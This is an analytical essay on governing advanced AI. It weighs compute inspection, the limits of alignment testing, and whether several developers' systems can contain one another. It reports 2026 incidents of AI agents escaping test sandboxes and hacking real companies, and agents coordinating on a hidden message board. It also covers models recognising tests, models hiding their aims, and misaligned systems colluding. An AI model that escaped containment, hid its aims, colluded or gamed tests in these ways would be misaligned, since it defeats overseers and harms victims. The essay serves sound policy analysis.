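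The plan is optimistic about how much compute inspectors could find, estimating that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that states could declare to one another. He expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The plan also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating, provided the Americans carried out the plan competently. It calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

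Smuggling is the most obvious reason to doubt these figures. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.) The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. It would be no more than 1.5 per cent of the world's chips only if the world had at least 44 million. AI 2040 assumes about 200 million at the start of 2029, so even Epoch AI's highest estimate would be below 1.5 per cent. But the estimates cover smuggling only through 2025, and a manufacturer's sales records are likely to give the wrong address for smuggled chips.

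If most of the missing chips are in China, the United States could account for 98.5 per cent of the world's chips but a smaller share of China's. For example, if China had a tenth of the world's chips and the missing 1.5 per cent were all Chinese, 15 per cent of China's chips would be missing. The global figure therefore does not support the conclusion in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States could account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. Nor does anyone have a reliable total to start from. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered and attempts two separate estimates, one from chip supply and one from chip demand.

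Visits to data centres may not close the gap. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives describes smugglers who deceived inspectors after receiving notice of a visit. Surprise inspections would help, and the chemical weapons treaty already provides for them at 12 hours' notice. But in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) report that states tend not to request one when the suspect has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

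Inspectors could probably police the largest training runs once the equipment existed, but they would be less sure of finding a small secret project, and that gap would matter more the longer an agreement lasted. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that no agreement between states that distrust each other could work if academic-grade hardware could one day train a dangerous system. Even a perfect count of chips would show how much computing a developer did, which is very little evidence of what aims the system acquired.

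### Checking what developers do

Inspectors would enforce process rules by reading test records and incident reports, examining the barriers around a model and finding out who can order a halt. They could order a halt without warning to check that it works. Much of this resembles ordinary auditing, but to check containment, inspectors have to attack the barriers as well as read about them. Inspectors with good access can discover faults that a developer has missed, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

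Inspectors cannot yet certify that no faults remain. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that robust containment will take years, because AI capabilities are improving much faster than computer security. The simplest safeguard is to disconnect a model from the internet, or "airgap" it. Inspectors can check an airgap far more easily than a filter meant to allow some actions and block others.

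*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026), which had 420 signatures in one published version, urged organisations to airgap models with strong hacking abilities by default, at least initially. For models that need more access to the outside world, the signatories want an international body to standardise the best methods of alignment and containment. Developers would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record them, and the reports would eventually become public.

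The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The letter's practical requests do not depend on who is right, since a registry would be useful whether a model escaped through bad engineering, bad aims or both. The signatories also ask for best practices in alignment as well as containment, but they admit that people have only a limited ability to predict whether a model's actions will cause a security failure. The proposed body could collect and compare alignment methods but would still lack a way to confirm that they had worked.

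Demis Hassabis called for an international organisation to help set protocols for new models, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report carried by 6abc.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI. She may be right that the Commission has enough legal power, but the Act does not set a measurable level of alignment, so the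 Commission would have to decide for itself when a model's aims were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing it.

Illinois relies on annual audits, which may be too slow for this industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely use protocols from 1997. An annual auditor might examine a model that the company is about to replace.

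Timing also causes trouble when rules apply only to a release. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim reports that the commentator Dave Kasten considered the 30-day review period introduced by an American executive order a reasonable compromise, but was more concerned about models that companies use internally. Kasten noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it. OpenAI's escapes in 2026 also came before release, so process rules have to begin during training, when companies are most reluctant to admit outsiders.

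### Who lets the inspectors in?

A developer's own reports are a poor substitute for inspectors' access to its systems. The United Nations brief notes that several countries' laws require developers to document their systems' capabilities, but warns that this documentation does not replace external oversight. It recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can safely confirm or contradict what their employers claim.

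Even willing companies may be unable to admit an inspector if their government objects. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American labs from giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, two days before the scientists published their letter.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have the same weakness. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the IAEA can investigate a violation but must leave punishment to the UN Security Council and individual governments. After inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, sanctions led to a deal with more extensive inspections, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban opened no official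 investigation.

International ownership has an advantage over inspection because the staff of a single project would work on site and could examine the system during training without asking a foreign government for permission each time. They would keep that access only as long as the host country respected the treaty.

Recruitment favours developers too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government could pay AI inspectors more, and this problem seems much easier to fix than access. But neither better pay nor better access would give inspectors a test for alignment.

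### Why nobody can certify alignment

An inspector looking for nerve gas has to establish whether a substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that an AI inspector has to establish whether a capability is dangerous, since the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Alignment is even harder to inspect. Inspectors can confirm a capability when a system succeeds at a task, but a system that behaves well in a test may have good aims or may just have a reason to behave while it is being watched.

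Evaluations also sample only a small part of what a system might do. If it passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A system that met that limit and took a million actions a day could still fail on hundreds of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when a system has a real opportunity to escape human control.

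Some models can recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information that a user needed. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in their tests from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also remarked more often that a situation looked like a test, and the experiments showed that models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

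A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters to an inspector. Suppose one system in five is misaligned, and an aligned system passes a certain test 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that a misaligned system passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Probability of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (it rarely recognises the test) | 3% | 82% |
| 90% (it usually recognises the test) | 19% | 33% |

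A pass on the better test is very reassuring, but a pass on the other barely lowers the probability of misalignment from its initial 20 per cent. Developers do not know which row describes their own tests. To find out, they would need a collection of systems that they already knew to be misaligned in the way they fear. They can make some deliberately, as in the reward hacking experiments, but these may differ from a capable system that became misaligned by accident.

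Inspectors might get better evidence from a model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in words before they act, and a person or another AI system can read those words for signs of bad intent. Researchers call a model "monitorable" when this checking works well. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was reduced. A company could therefore follow a rule to monitor its models' reasoning and get less protection from it with a new model. Plan A expresses the hope that developers will have no reason to adopt unreadable reasoning once the race has ended. That is plausible, but a developer might lose readability without choosing to.

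Test results and readable reasoning could both mislead if a capable system hid its aims until it no longer needed to. Kokotajlo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, calls this a core reason nobody can fix alignment in a month or two.

Safety cases can avoid this difficulty for a while, though they do not remove it. A developer can write one without claiming that its system is aligned. *Introducing Plan A* assumes in its safety case that the system may want to escape and argues that it could not. The data centre's connection to the outside would be so slow that copying the model weights over it would take decades. Guards would search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor the model, and people would keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems, under close guard, to see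 how far they got. OpenAI also discussed safety cases in a September 2026 text.

Inspectors could check all of those precautions. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the case might hold for systems about as capable as the best human experts, but that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence. Beyond the level of human experts, a safety case would have to show what goals the system has, and nobody knows what evidence would be enough.

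### The same gap under ownership

A single project would need that evidence as much as any inspector. MAGIC would require proof of safety, and MacAskill's draft includes a scaling policy, but neither provides a test, so moving the work to an international laboratory would leave the same gap in knowledge.

International ownership might still make the lack of standards easier to manage. An inspector who wants to stop a company usually has to show that it broke a rule, and the company can dispute the finding. The head of an internationally owned project could stop work because the results looked odd, without having to tie that concern to an existing standard. This freedom is valuable when a danger is unfamiliar. But the head could also dismiss the odd results, and member states would find it hard to object without a standard of their own.

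Inspectors could instead enforce a ceiling on capability or compute. They don't need a theory of alignment to establish that a training run used more compute than an agreement allowed. Scher and colleagues propose a halt based on such limits, under which people could still use current AI applications. A capability ceiling is less secure, because a model that recognised a test might deliberately do badly on it. Even so, a ceiling lets governments restrain companies before anyone can say what an aligned system looks like.

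Somebody would eventually have to decide whether to raise the ceiling. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Yet *Introducing Plan A* gives several reasons for finishing within a decade or two. Hidden projects would make progress, better chips and algorithms would make the ceiling harder to enforce, and the agreement might collapse. The START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before being suspended in 2023 and expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Governments might therefore face strong pressure to raise the ceiling before they had good evidence that doing so was safe.

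### What harm could a premature standard do?

If inspectors made the best available tests the standard, the worst consequence would be false confidence. Denaturing had this effect in the 1946 plan, where it became a reason to let fuel circulate even though the experts themselves doubted the safeguard. An AI company with a certificate of alignment could give its system more access, with fewer people watching, and cite the certificate if anyone objected, whereas without one it would at least have to defend the decision.

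A published pass mark also changes what developers train for. A company whose model failed would retrain it until it passed, and the OpenAI and Apollo results suggest that the model might learn to recognise the tests during retraining. Inspectors could keep some tests secret, but developers would learn about them from each failure. Test results would be less informative about a model when more of the company's revenue depended on passing.

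Some rules would become formalities because their main term is undefined. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a call by international scientists for no AI system to improve itself without explicit human approval and help, but notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who signs off on hundreds of AI-proposed changes a day, and understands few of them, has arguably given explicit approval. An inspector could confirm the signatures but, without clear criteria, could not determine whether the approval was meaningful.

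Bad standards can also hurt careful developers. A company that searches hard for escapes and deception will find more of them than one that hardly looks. If a regulator treated reported incidents as evidence of bad conduct, the careful company would look worse. The scientists' letter calls for public reports for both learning and accountability, but these aims may conflict, since people who expect blame tend to report less. Mandatory reporting only partly solves this, because a company cannot report what it never noticed.

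Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that regulation might backfire. They want any measure to avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage or creating a regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. An expensive certificate could easily concentrate power this way, since the largest companies could afford the tests and would probably help to write them. Fist and colleagues still think governments should start work now on verification and on thresholds for dangerous research, because slowing AI development will be impossible to arrange at short notice.

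Governments could avoid much of the false confidence by letting a failed test block a model but not letting a pass clear it. In the illustration above, failing even the test that a misaligned system usually recognises raises the probability of misalignment from 20 to 33 per cent, which is a good reason to pause and investigate. Passing it lowers the probability by only one percentage point, so permission to continue would have to rest on containment and the capability ceiling. Companies would then have a motive to run as few tests as possible, so the rule would have to specify which tests they run and let inspectors add others.

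## Do several AI developers keep each other's systems in check?

If nobody can certify that an AI system is aligned, people might have to rely on other AI systems to stop one that is not. Inspection leaves several developers with systems of similar strength. If one were misaligned, the others could detect what it was doing, defend against it, or offer people a better deal. A single project's system would have no equal outside the project. But each additional developer also adds another chance that someone builds a misaligned system.

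### Balls from an urn

The argument against many developers appears in the replies to Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought paper on merging Western projects. One commenter borrowed Nick Bostrom's picture of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Each project that builds an advanced AI system draws a ball, which may be aligned or misaligned. The commenter thinks a misaligned system does far more harm than an aligned one does good, so people should make alignment more likely and build advanced AI systems as rarely as possible. The commenter's ideal is one tightly controlled process in which people inspect each system, use the aligned ones for alignment research, and build another only when they are confident of the result.

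This would hold even without a race. It also differs from the unilateralist's curse, because five labs could all make the same careful decision and one could still be unlucky.

A defender of the paper replied that one good lab might save the rest by sharing a solution to alignment, showing by experiment that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, or working out safe practices that are also profitable. The commenter thought these achievements would have a 75, 30 and 20 per cent chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to competitors. The defender also guessed that people would be safer with five projects of which two had solved alignment than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of having solved it, but accepted that the reverse could become true once AI systems could design world-ending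 weapons.

### How good would the checks have to be?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each build one system, and that each system has a 0.10 chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that all five are aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 0.41, compared with 0.10 for a single project.

Now suppose the other developers' systems contain each misaligned system with probability c = 0.8. Each developer then has a 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 chance of producing a misaligned system that nobody contains. For n developers,

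chance of an uncontained system = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ,

which for five developers is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10. That is almost exactly the risk from the single project, whose system nobody else could contain. The break-even value of c is about 0.79, and it rises with the number of developers.

| Developers | Chance that at least one system is misaligned | Containment needed to match a single project |
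|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The last row is a problem for Plan A, under which dozens more companies would catch up with the leaders. More companies would also mean more systems watching for trouble, so c might rise too, though the twentieth system would probably add much less to c than the second.

The break-even point also depends on how careful the monopoly is. If a single project had a p of 0.05 while the five companies stayed at 0.10, the companies' systems would have to contain 90 per cent of misaligned systems to do as well. But a treaty that slowed every developer might bring the companies down to 0.05 too, which would return the break-even point to about 80 per cent. A monopoly might instead become less careful without outside critics. If its p rose to 0.20 while the companies stayed at 0.10, the companies' systems would need to contain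 only 56 per cent.

A single project also takes this risk more than once, because it trains successive generations of systems. If it trained five, each with an independent 0.10 chance of misalignment, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be the same 0.41. Advancing in small steps, as proposed for MAGIC, therefore helps only if each step is much safer than one large jump.

### When developers share a flaw

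Alignment failures at different developers are probably correlated, because frontier developers use similar training methods, train on much of the same public text, and hire one another's staff. If their training shares a flaw, all their systems may be misaligned at the same time, leaving none to contain the others.

The next table shows how the chance of an uncontained misaligned system depends on how much of each developer's risk comes from a flaw that affects all five. Each developer's total risk stays at 0.10.

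| Chance that the others contain a system with its own separate flaw | All flaws separate | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The last column never changes because five developers with the same flaw are in effect one developer. Shared flaws weaken the urn argument, since the extra draws are not fully independent. They also make developers less able to check each other's systems, and this loss is large if the checks would otherwise have been very good. In the bottom row, sharing half the risk more than doubles the danger.

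Shared blind spots, by contrast, would lower c without reducing the number of misaligned systems. Even if four of the five systems were aligned, they might all overlook the same warning signs in the fifth.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured how far models share blind spots, though mainly on exam questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

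similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher score means that they make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. A preliminary check suggested that using a different architecture might not be enough to make the mistakes less alike.

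They also tested models as judges, which is closer to what checks between developers would require. Nine models marked the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because models that resemble a capable judge tend to be capable themselves. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

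Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guesses. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

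Separate ownership made little difference. In the regressions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. A shared base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only in the second set, added about 8 points. More accurate models had more errors in common even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

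These results are good evidence that adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. They are weaker evidence about misalignment, because two models can make the same mistake in chemistry and still have different aims. The models tested are also older than the current frontier models, but the trend as models become more capable gives no reason to expect newer ones to be more diverse.

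### Four companies and one contractor

Developers can also fail in the same way because they rely on the same outside companies. In 2026, models from four competing developers broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests run by one contractor, the Israeli company Irregular.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that all three cases involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August, and Meta announced one the next day. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to Pardesi and Dey's *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (2026). In September Google confirmed that Gemini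 had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of the break-ins happened because Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real web address.

Irregular argued that the earlier disclosures were not "materially separate incidents", because they came from one test scenario. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". His objection is fair as far as the victims are concerned. But if Irregular's account is right, four companies shared a single layer of protection, although an observer might have assumed each had its own.

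The episode is less clear as evidence of misalignment. Google denied that its case was misalignment, and Anthropic considered its own closer to an operational failure. Although the developers shared the faulty test, their models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 kept attacking, its Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Google reported that Gemini stopped too.

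Competition also helped expose the fault. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the following day. The two victims it reached had noticed nothing. If there had been only a single project, no other lab's disclosure could have prompted such a search.

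This kind of check fails when a company stays silent. On 7 August, Irregular refused to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later, after a newspaper report. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had not thought the case warranted disclosure because the victims suffered no harm.

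Inspectors could require every developer to report such incidents to the others. But if they ran one set of tests in one environment, a mistake in either would affect every developer. Inspection would therefore need several independent testers to benefit from having several developers.

### Can the others stop a system they have caught?

Detecting a misaligned system is not enough if attack is easier than defence. The commenter who proposed the urn argument thinks attack is easier, because people die easily and a system might gain control by threatening a small number of them. On this view, having an aligned system three months before somebody else builds a misaligned one would not help much. An attacker with an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everybody.

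One of Anthropic's incidents is a small example of the problem. Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's network. An hour is quick for an ordinary intrusion, but it would be too slow to stop an attack that did irreversible damage in minutes.

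Whether several developers' systems can keep each other in check probably depends on the type of attack. Developers could use other AI systems to find and repair software faults before an attacker exploits them, but they have fewer ways to protect people from a new disease at short notice. The checks also depend on the developers staying roughly equal. If one company automated its research and moved a year ahead, the others' systems might be no more use against its system than today's would be against a superintelligence. A capability ceiling would help by stopping any one developer from pulling far ahead.

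Nobody has measured c for systems that could threaten human control. Given the shared blind spots and the advantages of attack, it would be optimistic to assume that c exceeds 0.79, especially for systems much more capable than people. That assumption is more plausible for the weaker systems of the next few years, which have to work through computers and accounts that people and other AI systems can watch.

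The other systems might also help the attacker. With five developers and independent failures, the chance that at least two systems are misaligned is 0.08, about a fifth of the chance that at least one is. Two misaligned systems with different aims could still agree to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Each would have to trust the other to keep the bargain, which may be difficult. Systems that can inspect each other's code might manage this better than people do.

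There is little evidence so far that AI systems from different developers coordinate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another, but they all came from one company. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. OpenAI does not describe this as cooperation, and nothing suggests that the other agent left the token on purpose. Still, one system's misbehaviour made another's easier, and the arithmetic above does not account for that effect.

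### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any AI system rebelling. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), using "multipolar" to mean that many AI systems and organisations hold power. In his main story, companies hand management to AI systems because automated firms work faster and at lower cost. Firms that keep people in charge lose business. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, until nobody understands the economy well enough to redirect it. The economy eventually uses up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water. Each system does roughly what its owner wanted, and the harm comes from competition between the owners.

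Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people partly because governments need citizens' taxes and labour, and companies need workers and customers. If AI replaces most of that contribution, institutions lose a strong reason to respond to human wishes, and voting may not make up for the loss. Trouble in one area can spread to others, for example when AI-run companies use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

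Checks between developers don't protect against this, because every system could pass its rivals' scrutiny. More competition might speed it up. People with aligned AI advisers might see what was happening and agree to stop, but an adviser faithful to one company would also warn it that stopping alone meant losing to the others. Both works describe a mechanism and give reasons to expect it, but neither measures how likely it is.

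International ownership would remove competition between developers but leave most of the competition that Critch describes. Businesses and governments using the single project's models would still have reason to automate faster than their rivals. The project could slow this by restricting what it sold, but its members would lose the income they had joined to share. Governments could also impose the same restrictions on inspected companies by writing them into the agreement. The rules on how people use AI therefore seem to matter more for this danger than the number of developers.

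### Could a single project check itself?

A single project could try to get the benefits of several developers by having separate teams train their own systems on different data. The systems would monitor one another. The compromise version of MAGIC, with its network of fewer than ten labs, would suit this approach.

The studies of shared errors are moderately encouraging for a project that puts the teams under one owner. If separate companies' models already make many of the same mistakes, the project would lose little of that kind of diversity. It could even create more. Managers could use Goel and colleagues' measure to pick the least similar pair of systems to judge each other. They could also order teams to use different methods even where one method looked best, which competing companies have no reason to do.

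AI systems may also learn more from each other when they differ. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 kinds of task, and the stronger model improved more when the two made different mistakes. Within one project, teams could also give each other's systems full access to model weights and training records, which companies keep from competitors.

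Each additional system would be another chance of producing a dangerous one, but it could stay inside the facility until the others had examined it. The project would also have to keep the teams' safeguards separate. If all of them used the same sandbox or the same testing contractor, one mistake could defeat every check, as it did for Irregular's clients.

Rival companies can gain from exposing faults in one another's systems, but a team inside the project would report to the same managers as the team it was criticising, and those managers could reject its findings or cut its budget. If a system escaped despite the internal checks, the outside world would have only weaker systems to resist it with, unless the project had kept some of its own systems in reserve and could still trust them.

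## Does one project find errors and methods as well as many?

Trying several methods and facing outside critics are separate benefits, and a single project could have one without the other. A team can do good research even if its managers are able to suppress its findings, and many competing companies may all rely on the same mistaken idea.

### Several methods at once

Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Some researchers try to read a model's aims from its inner workings, some change how it is trained, and others look for ways to use a system safely without trusting it. The economist Richard Nelson analysed this kind of choice in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961) and argued that when early work is cheap and first estimates are unreliable, it is often better to start several designs and drop the weaker ones later.

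Suppose exactly one of five methods works, and each takes two years to test. Testing them one after another takes six years on average and ten at worst, while testing them together takes two. A single project with no rival could more easily wait that long than a company could. But an agreement to slow down might not last ten years, so the project would probably also want to test several methods at once.

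Scientists also have to avoid giving up on a good method too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists choosing between methods whose success rates they do not know. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and shares the results with some of the others. If everyone sees all the results, the group agrees quickly, but a run of bad luck with the better method can lead them all to drop it. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. Groups that share results less widely take longer to agree but settle on the better method more often.

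Zollman later gave the example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that this result holds mainly for hard problems, where there are few scientists, little data or only a small difference between the methods. Alignment may well be such a problem, given how much the attempts to reproduce the reward hacking results disagreed. But the effect in the model comes from the number of links between researchers, which need not depend on who employs them. One owner could keep its teams apart, and rival companies that published everything would be tightly linked.

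The Manhattan Project had one owner, but it pursued several methods because its scientific leaders could not tell in 1942 which way of making bomb material would succeed. The project built reactors to make plutonium and plants at Oak Ridge for three ways of enriching uranium, and it eventually used all three in sequence to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. At Los Alamos, a small group worked on implosion while most of the effort went into a simpler design. When plutonium-240 ruled out the simpler design for plutonium in 1944, the laboratory could turn to implosion.

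The same project abandoned a fourth way of enriching uranium, the gas centrifuge. That was reasonable in wartime, but a Soviet programme later made centrifuges practical, and they are now the standard method. A single owner has to decide which research to stop, and in this case other countries could continue it.

Managers at Oak Ridge could also measure how much enriched uranium each plant produced. The managers of an AI project would have no comparable measure of alignment, so they would have to rely more on their own opinion of which team was right.

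### Brundage's case for pooling

Competition also wastes scarce expertise. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the best safety engineer now helps only one company, which might not have the most capable model. Companies keep secrets for commercial reasons as well as security, so several teams may be solving the same problem without knowing it. He compares this to having one person construct each building alone, without the time or expertise to do it well.

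The collaboration he proposes would start with secure chips and data centres, then move on to safety research. Companies would let competitors' experts attack their models to find faults (red teaming). Scientists elsewhere would be able to study the inner workings of the newest models, on site or through special software. Today they mostly have to use open models that are somewhat behind. The companies would also agree on a common policy for building stronger systems. They would pool computing power, engineers and algorithms only after these steps, to develop one or a few systems well beyond human abilities.

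Most of the safety benefits in this plan come before the companies combine their development work. Inspected companies could share safety research and test each other's models too, if governments gave them the antitrust exemption that Brundage suspects his plan would need. A merger would reduce duplication more, because companies that still compete will share their safety methods more readily than the algorithms that improve their products.

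Brundage also notices that one company's publications fairly often surprise the others. He infers that their knowledge overlaps only partly, so pooling it would bring an immediate gain. But these surprises also suggest that separate companies discover different things. A merged project would benefit from those differences once, and would then have to stop its own teams from thinking alike.

He suggests trying a system in which the collaboration's own staff know only some of the algorithmic secrets, so that a leaker or defector could reveal only a part. He admits that this would be hard on the project's culture and might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Restricting knowledge this way would also bring back some of the duplication that the merger was meant to end.

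### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to be isolated left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the message board, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.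 The leaders of the response had not understood that the agents were working together. The agents set up a new board the next day.

They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know whose model it was (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

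On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. Nobody connected this with Hugging Face until the next day, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found an OpenAI address. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it had to compare records with Hugging Face to do so.

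Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and a victim could do the same if only one project existed. The incident is therefore better evidence for outside scrutiny than for having several developers. But Hugging Face did benefit from having a choice of models. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial models they tried first refused to help because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own computers. Under a monopoly, they might have had to use a much weaker model or ask for help from the project whose agents had attacked them.

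The failure inside OpenAI could easily happen again in a single project. The people who first saw the message board were not the ones who later had to judge how serious it was, and such gaps would be more likely in a project that divided its staff into compartments.

### What the outside investigators saw

After the disclosure, AI executives pressed OpenAI for a fuller explanation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to announce that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved.

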